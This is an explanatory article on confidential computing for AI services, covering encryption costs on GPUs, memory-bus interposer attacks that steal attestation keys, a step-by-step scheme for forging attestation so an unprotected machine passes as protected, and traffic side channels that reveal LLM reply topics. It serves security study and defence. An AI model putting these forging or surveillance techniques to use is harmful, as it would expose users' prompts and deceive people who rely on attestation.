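A companion protocol called TDISP lets a confidential virtual machine accept a device as trusted after checking the device's attestation report. The device can then read and write the virtual machine's private memory by DMA, and the IOMMU limits it to the pages it is permitted to use. This is faster than using a staging buffer in shared memory, but it requires more trust in the GPU, because flawed firmware could damage private memory that a GPU using a staging buffer couldn't reach.

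Direct access was slow to arrive. Nertney and Mandakolathur list it as an option for Blackwell in one place and as a future feature in another. According to Gu and colleagues, Nvidia's release notes for driver 590 still listed only staging buffers for Hopper and Blackwell. Linux gained its first support for PCIe link encryption in February 2026. Asad and Grunseid still had to use staging buffers for the tests they published in June.

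By then, engineers had found problems in the IDE standard. CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerabilities identified in PCIe Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protocol specification* (2025), published on 9 December by an American group that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, describes three. They concern the rules for handling packets rather than the cipher. When a device reads memory, it gives the request a number, called a tag, and the reply carries the same tag so that the device can match the two. Things can go wrong when packets arrive late or out of order:

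- **CVE-2025-9612.** A receiver might not notice that someone has changed the order of packets. It could then use an old value in place of a newer one.
- **CVE-2025-9613.** If a reply takes too long, the device gives up and may use the tag again for another request. A late reply, or one that an attacker injects, could then match the new request and deliver the wrong data.
- **CVE-2025-9614.** When an operator moves a device from one virtual machine to another, the link should change its keys and discard any packets still on the way. The standard didn't explain this well enough, so a write meant for the old virtual machine could take effect in the new one.

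AMD's *PCIe Specification Issues* (2025) rates the severity of each flaw at 1.8 out of 10, which is low. An attack would be complicated and require local access and high privileges. The score makes sense for an ordinary server but is less reassuring for a confidential one, because the scale reduces the score when an attacker needs high privileges. The operator, whom confidential computing should keep out, already has them. Still, neither notice describes a working attack.

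PCI-SIG, the industry group behind the PCIe standard, has issued a correction to version 6.0 and drafted stricter rules on the order of packets. The new rules will be part of versions 6.5 and 7.1, and manufacturers can also apply them to 5.x hardware. Operators have to install firmware updates from their suppliers. They can't rely on the operating system to alert them, because it may not detect that the link has accepted a stale packet.

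The CERT Coordination Center lists AMD and Intel as affected and Nvidia as not affected. It had recorded no answer from 19 of the 25 organisations it contacted, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. AMD believes its EPYC 9005 server processors may be vulnerable. A server with Nvidia GPUs may still need an update for its processor, which is the other end of the link. These flaws don't weaken copies through a staging buffer, because those copies don't depend on IDE.

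### What encryption costs

Published measurements of the slowdown range from almost nothing to more than a third:

| Test | GPUs | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Language model inference (Chrapek and colleagues) | H100 | 4–8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B (Nvidia) | B300 | 1.0–7.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, standard software (Asad and Grunseid) | One B200 | 34–39% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, improved software, 256-token replies (Asad and Grunseid) | One B200 | Under 1% |
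| MiniMax-M2.7, 2,048-token replies (Asad and Grunseid) | Eight B200s | About 3% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, 256-token replies (Asad and Grunseid) | Eight B200s | 14.4% |

Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) found in *Confidential LLM Inference* that the loss on Hopper shrank as they gave the GPU longer inputs or more requests at once. The B200 and B300 belong to the Blackwell generation. Nvidia advertises "98% of performance" for its B300 tests, but only two of its 14 results reached that level. The average loss was still small, at about 4%. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, so like Nvidia they have an interest in reporting low losses, though they also published the high ones.

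Encryption hardly affects the arithmetic on the GPU. The delays come from communication with the processor and between GPUs. For a single GPU, a rough estimate of the extra time is

T = n · c + V · (1/r₁ − 1/r₀),

where n is the number of times the processor launches work on the GPU, c the extra time per launch, V the amount of data that crosses the PCIe link, r₁ the encrypted copying speed and r₀ the normal one. Asad and Grunseid measured about 12 microseconds for c. Their tables show an encrypted speed of about 10 GB/s, compared with a normal speed of 51.6 GB/s.

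For a prompt of 32,000 tokens, V is tiny. At four bytes per token number, the prompt takes up 128 KB, and encryption adds about 10 microseconds plus a few more to set up the cipher. The KV cache for the same prompt is another matter. For Llama-3.1-8B it takes up about 4.2 GB, and if the service has moved it to main memory, fetching it back takes

4.2 · (1/10 − 1/51.6) ≈ 0.34 seconds

longer than without encryption. Asad and Grunseid also give a lower encrypted speed of 3.5 GB/s in their text, which would make the delay 1.1 seconds. Adding processor cores doesn't help, because the current software encrypts the data for each GPU on one core. With 16 threads, the speed to the GPU fell to 5.4 GB/s.

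Launches are often the bigger problem. An unmodified vLLM server issued about 185 of them for each round of tokens, which at 12 microseconds each comes to 2.2 milliseconds. Its output fell from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second, a loss of a third. Recording the whole sequence of routines in advance lets the processor launch it as one unit. In a test program with 181 launches per round, this cut the slowdown from 141% to 4%. Before the change, encryption had added 3.7 milliseconds to each round of that program. At 12 microseconds each, the launches account for only 2.2 of those milliseconds, so some may take longer than the estimate assumes.

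The 34–39% loss in the table has another cause. SGLang normally prepares the next round while the last token is still being copied back from the GPU. In confidential mode, the software has to wait for that copy to finish, which leaves the GPU idle. Moving the copy to a separate thread removes most of the delay. Asad and Grunseid report that this cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, about the same as without encryption. Their figure of under 1% comes from a model nine times larger, on which a fixed delay matters less, so the two rows aren't directly comparable.

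When several GPUs work together, NVLink encryption causes a slowdown that better software can't remove. The speed at which GPUs combined their partial results fell by 16%, from 185 to 156 GB/s, although the paper gives the drop as 10%. The effect on users depends on how much data the GPUs exchange. They exchange hundreds of megabytes to read a long prompt, but only kilobytes to write a token. This is why the performance loss on eight GPUs was 14.4% for short replies and only a few percent for long ones. Training requires large exchanges throughout, and it slowed down by 11–13% in the standard number format.

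Confidential mode can also slow services that spread their work over several servers, because it blocks GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card write straight into GPU memory. If one server processes the prompt and another generates the reply, the KV cache has to pass through the main memory of both. At 10 GB/s, the encrypted transfers of a 4.2 GB cache out of one GPU and into the other would take 0.84 seconds in total, plus the time on the network, unless the software overlaps the steps. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure such a service. They expect TDISP to allow direct transfers again once both the GPU and the network card support it.

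## Reading encrypted memory from the bus and borrowing attestation reports

A confidential virtual machine keeps its prompts and the keys it uses to encrypt traffic to the GPU in main memory. The processor encrypts this memory, but the chips are on separate modules. Someone with access to the server can put a device between a module and its slot and record the ciphertext as it passes. In 2025, researchers used such devices to extract keys from Intel and AMD servers without breaking the cipher.

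### Why the same data gives the same ciphertext

Intel's SGX protects a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine. On Intel servers, the processor encrypts main memory in blocks of 16 bytes. For data P at address a, it computes the ciphertext

C = E(P ⊕ T(a)) ⊕ T(a).

E is AES encryption with a secret key, ⊕ combines two blocks bit by bit, and T(a) is a value that the processor derives from the address with a second key, so the same data encrypts differently at different addresses. But the formula includes nothing that changes with every write, so writing the same data to the same address twice puts the same ciphertext on the bus twice. Cryptographers call such encryption deterministic. According to *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026), AMD's memory encryption is also deterministic.

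Suppose that an AI service checks each prompt for forbidden requests and stores the result, 0 for harmless or 1 for forbidden, in a block that it reuses for every prompt. The rest of the block is always zero. Someone recording the bus might see these ciphertexts, shortened here to two digits:

| Prompt | Hidden result | Ciphertext on the server | Ciphertext if a counter changed it at every write |
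|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 7C | 7C |
| 2 | 0 | 7C | 09 |
| 3 | 1 | E1 | B4 |
| 4 | 0 | 7C | 52 |

On the server, the observer can tell that the third result differs from the others. If the observer sent the first prompt and knows it was harmless, 7C means 0 and E1 must mean 1. The observer can then read every later result without decrypting anything. With a counter, the four ciphertexts would reveal nothing about the results.

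This is a dictionary attack, and it works best on data with few possible values. Prompts are poor targets because each block holds four token numbers at four bytes each, and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 2.7 × 10²⁰ different blocks.

Keys can be much easier to read. Signing software often processes a secret number a few bits at a time and fetches an entry from a table for each group of bits. With groups of four bits, the table has only 16 entries, so an observer who recognises the entries learns the number four bits at a time. In ECDSA, a common signature scheme, a signature (r, s) satisfies

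s = k⁻¹(h + r·d) mod n,

where h is a fingerprint of the message, n a public constant, d the signing key and k a secret number that the software picks for this one signature. Anyone who learns k can solve for d, so recording a single signature may be enough. Constant-time code, which takes equally long whatever the secret is, doesn't prevent this because the values themselves are recognisable on the bus.

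### What a counter would cost

Intel's original SGX, for PCs and small servers, did use counters. The processor increased a memory block's counter at every write and included the counter in the encryption. The counters were also in main memory, so an attacker could have restored an old block together with its old counter. To prevent this, SGX arranged the counters in a tree in which each level protected the one below, and kept the top level inside the processor.

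*Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025; first published by Intel in 2021) explains why Intel dropped the tree on larger servers. Each extra level lets the tree protect eight times as much memory, but the processor has to fetch the levels from memory to check a block. According to *SecScale* (2024), this overhead limited protected programs to 128–256 MB. Intel's servers now support up to 1 TB, which is 4,096 (8⁴) times 256 MB, so the tree would need four more levels, and a read could need up to four more memory accesses. Keeping the tree at its old height would take 4,096 times as much counter storage on the processor. At eight bytes for each 64-byte line, the counters would also fill an eighth of main memory, or 128 GB on a 1 TB server.

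An integrity tag adds less overhead. Intel (2026) describes an optional mode that stores a 28-bit check value for each line (the paper also gives 29 bits) in space that the memory normally uses for error correction. This takes no extra memory bandwidth, but it leaves fewer bits for correcting errors. If someone changes a line at random, the chance that its tag still matches is 1 in 268 million. The mode also improves protection against Rowhammer in main memory. It doesn't provide freshness, so an attacker who restores an old line along with its old tag passes the check. Equal data also still gives equal ciphertext.

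On its customer page, Intel describes its large protected memory as "encrypted and integrity-protected". Its technical papers support that description only for software attacks. In those papers, Intel promises confidentiality against physical attacks only if the attacker sees the ciphertext once, for example by removing a memory module and reading it. Johnson and colleagues state this condition in a note under a table.

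### WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail

Lee, Jung and colleagues had already tapped a server's memory bus in 2020. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* describes how they recorded the memory addresses, which the processor doesn't encrypt, and worked out which parts of memory a protected program was using. The equipment for such work reportedly cost around $170,000, so the risk seemed remote for most operators.

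Researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed WireTap on 30 September 2025. Their device reads memory traffic without altering it, and SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that they built it from second-hand electronics for less than $1,000. They compiled a dictionary of ciphertexts and recovered the key that an SGX server uses to sign attestation reports. Someone who stole this key could "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware", according to the researchers (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025).

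Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, is an active attack. Its device makes two addresses lead to the same place in memory, so the attacker can use one address to copy or replace ciphertext that belongs to the other. The processor then decrypts an old or foreign block as if it were current, because it has no counter to check the block against. Server firmware looks for duplicate addresses when the machine starts, but the device can behave normally until the check is over. The hardware costs less than €50, according to KU Leuven. On SGX, the attack let the researchers read and write protected memory at will.

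TEE.fail, which the WireTap researchers and their colleagues disclosed on 28 October 2025, extended the passive attack to DDR5, the memory in current servers. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that a hobbyist could build the equipment for under $1,000. The attacker also needs control of the server's operating system, which the server's operator already has. The researchers recorded a single signing operation on an Intel server with all current security updates and recovered its provisioning certification key, which certifies the machine's other attestation keys.

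AMD's newest server processors included a feature that hides a virtual machine's ciphertext from the hypervisor. The feature doesn't hide the ciphertext from a device attached to the bus, and the researchers used such a device to extract signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, inside a confidential virtual machine.

| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Passive | Active | Passive |
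| Memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| Affected products | SGX on 3rd-generation Intel Xeon | SGX on 3rd-generation Intel Xeon; AMD SEV-SNP | SGX and TDX on 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon and Xeon 6; SEV-SNP on AMD Zen 5 |
| Equipment | Under $1,000 | Under €50 | Under $1,000 |
| Result | SGX attestation key | Access to SGX memory, including attestation keys | Intel provisioning key; signing keys from a program on AMD |

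Once the equipment is ready, WireTap takes under 45 minutes and TEE.fail takes about 15, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 forum post by an engineer at Ritual, a blockchain company that uses TEEs.

### How an ordinary machine passes as a protected one

These devices can't read an H100's memory because it is inside the GPU's package. An attacker who wants a user's prompts can get them more easily by forging the attestation evidence that the user's software checks before sending them.

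Intel certifies each machine's provisioning key, the provisioning key certifies an attestation key, and the attestation key signs reports about the software on the machine. Someone with a stolen provisioning key can certify their own attestation key and use it to sign a report with any contents, on any computer. According to the Ritual engineer, Intel's checking software gave its highest trust level to a forged TDX report full of nonsensical measurements.

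An AI service normally has to show a GPU report as well. Asad and Grunseid describe the usual check as a TDX report together with one from Nvidia. The Nvidia report proves that a genuine GPU is running in confidential mode, but it did not identify the virtual machine that was using the GPU. A dishonest operator could therefore deceive a user as follows:

1. The user's software sends a random number that both reports must include, so that the operator can't reuse old ones.
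2. The operator's unprotected machine produces a processor report with the random number, the expected software and an encryption key that the operator controls. It signs the report with the stolen key.
3. The machine forwards the random number to a genuine GPU in another computer and passes on that GPU's report.
4. The user's software finds two valid signatures and sends the prompt, encrypted with the operator's key. The operator decrypts it and can run the model on any hardware.

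Chuang and colleagues did this to two applications built with dstack, a toolkit from Phala Network for running containers under TDX. One hosted programming notebooks and the other was a front end for a language model. Both ran without any TEE but passed Nvidia's attestation with a GPU report from a different computer, so the researchers didn't have to break anything on the GPU.

The stolen processor key matters more than the borrowed GPU report. *C8s* (2026), a design for running protected containers, treats the processor as the trust anchor for GPU attestation. If the processor's report is genuine, the user knows which software is in the virtual machine, and that software can check the attached GPU itself. An attacker with the stolen key can forge that report, so the software that is supposed to check the GPU may not be there.

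### Who is responsible for physical attacks

Intel and AMD don't consider these attacks flaws in their products. Responding to WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel wrote that both attacks were outside the protection its memory encryption offers, and that it would not issue a CVE, the usual public identifier for a vulnerability. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) did not change that position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP.

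Chuang and colleagues accept that the vendors never claimed complete protection from someone with physical access, but object that many customers use TEEs precisely because they don't want to trust the operator, who has that access. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) warned of this mismatch in June, before any of the three attacks became public.

The vendors helped create this expectation. In the paper with the note about seeing ciphertext once, Johnson and colleagues write that hardware owners would like to tell customers "you don't have to trust us to not reveal your data". The Confidential Computing Consortium, to which Intel and AMD belong, also lists bus monitoring among the attacks a TEE should address. Intel and AMD are right that they documented the limit, but a customer could easily have missed it.

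For a company that rents confidential virtual machines from a large cloud provider, the vendors' position is mostly reasonable. Other tenants, hackers and remote administrators can't attach anything to a memory module. A dishonest technician could, but would have to get the equipment past guards and install it on a server unnoticed. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, add that a provider would lose far more in reputation than it could gain by attacking its own customers. This argument is sensible, but it requires customers to trust the provider again, at least for physical security.

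The vendors' position fails when the operator is an unknown or interested party. Some networks let anyone with a suitable server earn money by running other people's AI workloads. A developer may also install a secret model on a customer's premises and rely on a TEE to keep the customer from copying the weights. In both cases, the person the TEE is meant to keep out owns the machine and can work on it undisturbed. The researchers are right that current server TEEs are unsuitable for these uses.

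Even a service in a well-guarded data centre may be exposed, because a key stolen from one server can sign reports for a machine anywhere. If the user's software accepts any genuine Intel processor, someone who redirects the user's connection can substitute a fake server. Rezabek and colleagues point out that a report shows what is running but not where. For example, Google publishes the firmware for its confidential virtual machines, and according to the Ritual engineer, someone could run it on a server in a basement and get a TDX report that looks like one from Google's cloud. Good physical security therefore helps users only if their software can tell which machines are in the guarded data centre.

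### Linking the processor and GPU reports

One fix is to make the processor's attestation report cover the GPU's. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a system in which software in the virtual machine obtains the GPU report and includes it in the user data field of the processor's TDX report. The field has only 64 bytes, so in practice it would hold a hash of the GPU report. The signature on the TDX report then covers both reports.

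This prevents an operator from combining a genuine processor report with a GPU report obtained separately. It doesn't stop someone with a stolen processor key, who can sign any combination. A stronger design would have the GPU sign a fingerprint of the encryption keys it has agreed on with the virtual machine. The attacker would then have to use a genuine GPU in confidential mode and could no longer borrow a report from one doing other work. But a fake virtual machine could still read each prompt before encrypting it for the GPU.

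*PAL*M* (2026), an attestation design for large generative models, leaves bus devices and swapped GPUs out of scope, so its attestations are only as reliable as the server's physical security.

### Proving where the machine is

A user can also require proof that the processor belongs to an organisation with guarded premises. Each processor has a unique identifier that appears in its attestation evidence. In Sakurai's TEE Anchor, the organisation signs a certificate for each identifier, and the user's software checks the identifier in the attestation evidence against these certificates. A key stolen from someone else's server doesn't help an attacker, because the vendor's certificate ties that key to the other server's identifier.

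Sakurai measured about 5 milliseconds of extra checking time. Data Center Execution Assurance, the alternative from Rezabek and colleagues, uses a trusted platform module (TPM) that the cloud provider has certified. A TPM is a separate security chip or a virtual version of one, and reading it takes 300 to 550 milliseconds. This delay matters less if a user's software checks once per connection rather than once per prompt. The bigger drawback is that an attacker can also target the TPM.

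| Method | Who vouches for the machine | Processors | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key | Cloud provider registered with AMD | AMD | In AMD's firmware specification |
| Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | Intel | Part of Intel's attestation software |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | Cloud provider, through a TPM | Intel, in the prototype | Prototype on Google Cloud |
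| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Witnesses from several organisations | Those with a unique identifier | Early operation |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation | Intel, AMD and Arm | Prototype; Arm tested only in emulation |

Most of these methods prove who owns a server rather than where it is. An owner could move a certified server to an unguarded room, and its certificate would remain valid until someone revoked it. The Proof of Cloud Alliance sends people to inspect machines, which gives better evidence of location but is hard to do for thousands of processors.

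Guarding the building doesn't protect attestation keys that an attacker can steal with software. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes such an attack on AMD's EPYC Milan, the first processors with SEV-SNP. AMD had introduced attestation keys that depend on the firmware version, so that users could reject machines with old, vulnerable firmware. The researchers extracted the root secret behind those keys without touching the hardware, and an attacker with that secret could make an outdated machine appear up to date.

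### Revoking keys and encrypting with freshness

Vendors can revoke the certificate of a machine whose key someone has stolen, but they first have to learn of the theft, and a device that only listens to the bus leaves no trace in the server's memory. An organisation with its own certificates, as in TEE Anchor, can act without waiting for the vendor. The owner of an Intel server can give the machine a new identity with a factory reset. This helps an honest owner who bought the server second-hand, since a previous owner may have copied its keys, but it doesn't stop a dishonest owner, who could steal the new key.

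Encryption with freshness would remove the cause of the passive attacks, but it needs new processors. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change the memory encryption with a microcode update. As of 2026, Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for a hardware fix, partly because Intel has already abandoned the slower, safer design.

Until then, programmers can add freshness themselves. Intel suggests putting random bits next to sensitive data and changing them at every write. If half of each 16-byte block were random, the ciphertext would rarely repeat, but the data would take up twice as much space, so the 4.2 GB KV cache in the earlier Llama example would grow to 8.4 GB. Doubling the space is acceptable for a few keys but not for everything in memory. The method also requires changes to every program that handles the keys, including the encryption libraries.

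Intel's integrity mode can help against Battering RAM, and recent Xeon processors already include it. It doesn't stop TEE.fail, which changes nothing in memory.

### Changes by late 2026

Intel has made the most progress on proof of ownership. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), published in July, gives a draft format for the owner's signed statement. The Ritual engineer had complained earlier in the year that Intel's tools weren't ready, but by September Sakurai reported that Intel was shipping them. The statements work only for Intel processors, and each owner still has to issue them. AMD's equivalent is meant for cloud providers, so a small hosting company probably can't use it.

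In the first half of 2026, the large cloud providers differed in whether they signed evidence that a confidential virtual machine was running in their cloud, according to the Ritual engineer. Microsoft's Azure did, but users couldn't fully check the Microsoft software underneath. Google didn't for ordinary confidential virtual machines, though it was reportedly working on it. It did sign statements for Confidential Space, a managed service that runs containers. Amazon's Nitro signs its own attestation documents but doesn't encrypt memory the way Intel and AMD do, so the customer has to trust Amazon.

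Smaller services mostly restricted who could run their machines. Phala, which rents out GPUs for AI work and whose toolkit the TEE.fail researchers had attacked, is one of the companies behind Proof of Cloud. Secret Network, a blockchain for private data, let servers on Azure join without individual approval but required others to be approved by a vote or be on a list. The Ritual engineer found that every network that published a response either already required more than a valid attestation report to admit a machine or began to do so.

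## What packets, power and emissions reveal to an outside observer

A network observer without access to the server can still learn something about a conversation from the size and timing of its encrypted packets. Chat services reveal a lot this way because they send their replies in very small pieces.

### Why replies arrive one token at a time

A language model chooses each token based on the prompt and everything it has written so far, so it can't start on the tenth token before it has finished the ninth. For every token, the GPU has to read the model's weights from its memory, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. If W is the size of the weights and B is the speed of the memory, one token takes at least

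t = W / B.

A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each has 140 GB of weights, which the GPUs must read to generate each token. If an operator splits the weights between two H100s, each of which reads about 3,350 GB per second, a token takes at least 140 / 6,700 seconds, or 21 milliseconds, and a reply of 500 tokens takes more than ten seconds. Some models are faster because they use only part of their weights for each token. The GPUs can generate a token for each of many users every time they read the weights, which makes the service cheaper but doesn't speed up any single reply.

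Few people want to look at an empty screen for ten seconds, so services stream their replies as the model writes them.

### What the size of a packet gives away

TLS encrypts data in units called records. The ciphers that most services use with it turn n bytes of text into n bytes of ciphertext and add a fixed overhead C, so

size of record = size of text + C.

Suppose C is 28 bytes and an observer sees records of 31, 34 and 29 bytes. Subtracting 28 from each gives tokens of 3, 6 and 1 bytes. An English letter takes one byte, and a token usually includes the space before the word. The reply could be "She slept.", but "Leo cried." and many other sentences also fit. Some services used to repeat the whole reply so far in every message. With such a service, the records would be 31, 37 and 38 bytes, and the observer could get the same lengths from the differences between them.

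Recovering text from token lengths is hard because many sentences share the same lengths. In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) give the example "She has a … and a …", with a four-letter noun in the first gap and a five-letter noun in the second. English has enough such nouns for about 796,000 versions. To choose between candidates, the researchers trained one language model to predict the first sentence of a reply from its token lengths, and a second to predict each later sentence with the help of the one before. They trained both on GPT-4 replies from UltraChat, a public data set of conversations, because AI assistants often reuse the same phrases.

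The abstract reports that this attack accurately reconstructed 29% of an assistant's replies and revealed the topic of 55%, but those figures cover only the first sentence of each reply. For whole replies, they were 5.5% and 38%. The test for a correct topic was also lenient. One reconstruction counted as a success even though it changed "liver function" to "sleep patterns" in a sentence about the harms of alcohol, which would mislead anyone who wanted to know about the user's health.

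On real traffic, the attack found the topic of the first sentence in 38% of replies from ChatGPT's website and 41% from Microsoft's Copilot, although the researchers had not trained it on Copilot's replies. The rate fell to 18% for OpenAI's programming interface (API), which sent tokens in pairs. Of the 16 services the researchers examined in 2024, 11 were vulnerable and three more were possibly vulnerable. Many have since changed how they send replies.

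### Looking for one topic

A government that wants to know who is asking about a banned subject may only need to recognise the subject, without reading the text. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether encrypted traffic makes this possible, on 28 models from major providers. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one 100 times. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, recorded the sizes and times of the encrypted records, and trained classifiers to pick out the money-laundering conversations.

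They scored each classifier by the area under its precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, and recall is the share of conversations on the topic that the classifier flags. A perfect classifier scores 100%. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 97%. The paper's text gives 98% for these 17, but several scores in its table are lower. Amazon's Nova Lite leaked least, at 71%. Record sizes usually revealed more than timing did.

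These scores come from a data set in which almost half of the conversations were about money laundering. In real traffic, hardly any would be. If there are N unrelated conversations for every one on the topic, the precision is

P = r / (r + N · f),

where r is the recall and f is the share of unrelated conversations that the classifier flags by mistake. Take a classifier that catches 90% of the conversations on the topic and wrongly flags 1% of the others. With N = 10,000, it raises about 100 false alarms for each 0.9 correct ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is right.

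McDonald and Bar Or projected how their classifiers would perform with N = 10,000. For 17 models, the classifiers would catch 5–20% of the conversations on the topic with 100% precision. For GPT-4o on Microsoft's cloud, the classifier scored 90.1% in the original test, but its projected precision at 5% recall was only 1.1%, or about 90 false alarms for each correct detection.

The 100% figure needs some caution because, by the statistical rule of three, a classifier that makes no mistakes on n conversations could still have a true error rate of about 3/n. Even if the test had included all 11,716 unrelated conversations, f could be as high as 0.026%. At 20% recall, precision could then be as low as 7%. McDonald and Bar Or also advise reading these projections conservatively.

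In a larger test with 121,111 conversations, the classifiers kept improving as the researchers added training data. An observer who watches the same user for weeks can also reduce false alarms by waiting until several conversations are flagged. If mistakes were independent, a classifier that wrongly flags 1% of conversations would wrongly flag both of two given conversations only once in 10,000 times.

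### Recognising the model and the kind of task

For *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded 60,000 conversations with ten open models of about 3 to 15 billion parameters. A classifier identified the model from the packets alone about 96% of the time. It could even distinguish two models with the same basic design but different later training.

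Identifying what the user wanted was harder. The researchers divided prompts into six kinds, such as summaries, code and mathematics. Using only the reply's packets, the classifier chose the right kind 67.4% of the time, compared with 16.7% for random guessing. The abstract gives 76.7%, which doesn't match the detailed results. The classifier often confused code with mathematics, since replies to both tend to consist of many similar steps.

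AI agents, which call a model repeatedly to carry out a task, produce longer patterns. When several agents worked together, an observer could use the traffic of just one to identify which of ten kinds of task the group was doing with 66.5% or 78% accuracy, depending on how the agents were organised.

The most informative feature was the burst, an unbroken run of packets in one direction. Pouryousef and colleagues conclude that a defence that hides only packet sizes or only timing would not stop the main leak. Their experiment doesn't fully support this, because they removed the size measurements from the classifier's input but left in the number of bytes per burst, which also depends on packet size. Padding the packets would change both. The researchers also recorded traffic from their own server, with no internet delays, and gave the classifier the start and end of each conversation, so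 an observer on a busy network would probably do worse.

### How speculative decoding shows in traffic

Reading the weights takes up most of the time for each token, so a large model can check five tokens in hardly more time than it needs to write one. Speculative decoding takes advantage of this by having a small, fast model draft the next few tokens, which the large model then checks in one pass. The large model keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects and replaces the rejected token with its own. If it accepts the whole draft, it adds one more token.

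Suppose that the draft has k tokens and the large model accepts each one with probability a. The average number of tokens per pass is then

(1 − a^(k+1)) / (1 − a).

With drafts of four tokens, this comes to 3.4 tokens per pass if a is 0.8 and 1.9 if a is 0.5. Predictable text, such as a standard legal clause, therefore arrives in larger groups than surprising text. If the service sends each group in one packet, the packet's size indicates how many tokens the large model accepted. If it sends each token separately, several packets arrive almost together, followed by a pause. Either way, the observer sees a sequence of group sizes, such as 5, 5, 1, 2, that depends on what the model wrote.

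In *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024) tried to identify which of 50 known prompts a user had sent. They tested four versions of speculative decoding at two temperature settings, which control how randomly the model chooses tokens. Random guessing would be right 2% of the time.

| Version | Accuracy at temperature 0.3 | Accuracy at temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
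| REST | 100% | 99.6% |
| BiLD | 95.2% | 63.6% |
| LADE | 91.6% | 61.2% |
| EAGLE | 77.6% | 24% |

Identifying one of 50 prompts is much easier than working out what a real user asked, because real users can ask anything. The second attack that Wei and colleagues describe may worry companies more. Some systems take their drafts from a store of existing text instead of a small model. An attacker who sent suitable prompts could work out the contents of this store at more than 25 tokens per second. At that rate, copying a million tokens would take about 11 hours, so the store shouldn't contain confidential documents.

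Carlini and Nasr studied the timing of such techniques more generally in a 2024 paper. According to its abstract, which Schneier's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* (2026) reprints, they could tell medical questions from coding questions on open-source systems with over 90% precision. On ChatGPT and Claude, they could tell certain messages apart or infer the user's language. An active attacker could recover phone numbers and credit card numbers from messages, but only on the open-source systems.

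In *NetEcho*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured separately how much the group sizes and the token lengths reveal. They sent medical questions on ten topics to several services. On DeepSeek's website, they could identify the topic 73% of the time from the number of tokens per group alone, and adding the token lengths raised this to 98%. DeepSeek's model predicts several tokens at once, which affects traffic in much the same way as speculative decoding. On GPT-4o's API, they could identify the topic only 11% of the time from the group sizes alone, about as good as guessing, but 73% of the time when they added the lengths.

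The same researchers report recovering about 70% of the information in whole conversations, including the user's prompts. They built their medical prompts from structured records and included a list of diseases for the model to choose from. An open-ended conversation has far more possibilities, so this result is weak evidence about ordinary chats.

### Hardware limits and software choices

Memory speed limits how fast a model can reply, and a software update can't change that. Each model therefore has a typical pace, which depends on the size of its weights and the GPUs that run it. Other tenants' work competes for the same hardware and disturbs this pace, adding some noise to an observer's recording.

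Packet sizes are a software choice. The hardware doesn't require a service to send one token per packet or leave the packets unpadded. TLS 1.3, the current version, has a standard way to pad records, but the application decides whether to use it. A service that sent each reply all at once when it was complete would reveal only the reply's total length and the time it took. But McDonald and Bar Or cite research in which the number of tokens in a translation revealed the target language.

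Speculative decoding is also a software choice, but programmers adopted it because of the memory limit. Turning it off removes the groups but, in the example above, would make replies two to three times slower.

Faster memory would help if services used it to finish replies sooner. With memory ten times as fast, the 500-token reply would take about a second, and there would be little reason to stream it. But companies may well use the extra speed for larger models and longer replies instead.

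### Padding, batching and fake packets

McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences, each on a version of GPT-4o mini, a model that leaked a lot and was hard to protect. The service can add a random number of bytes to each message (random padding), send several tokens together (batching), or send fake packets at random moments (packet injection).

| Defence | Classifier's score before | Score after | What the observer still gets | Main cost |
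|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% | Timing, and sizes on average | Some extra data |
| Batches of five tokens | 98.2% | 94.8% | Total size and timing of each batch | Text appears in small jumps |
| Packet injection | 98.1% | 93.3% | A noisy version of both | Two to three times as much traffic |

The remaining scores are still high, but a few points make a large difference because real conversations on the topic are so rare. Before any defence, the attack scored 93.4% in the main test against GPT-4o mini on Microsoft's cloud. Its projected precision was 100% at 5% recall but only 2.3% at 10% recall. McDonald and Bar Or think random padding probably makes the attack impractical with current methods. That seems fair for mass surveillance, but less so for someone who watches one person over a long time.

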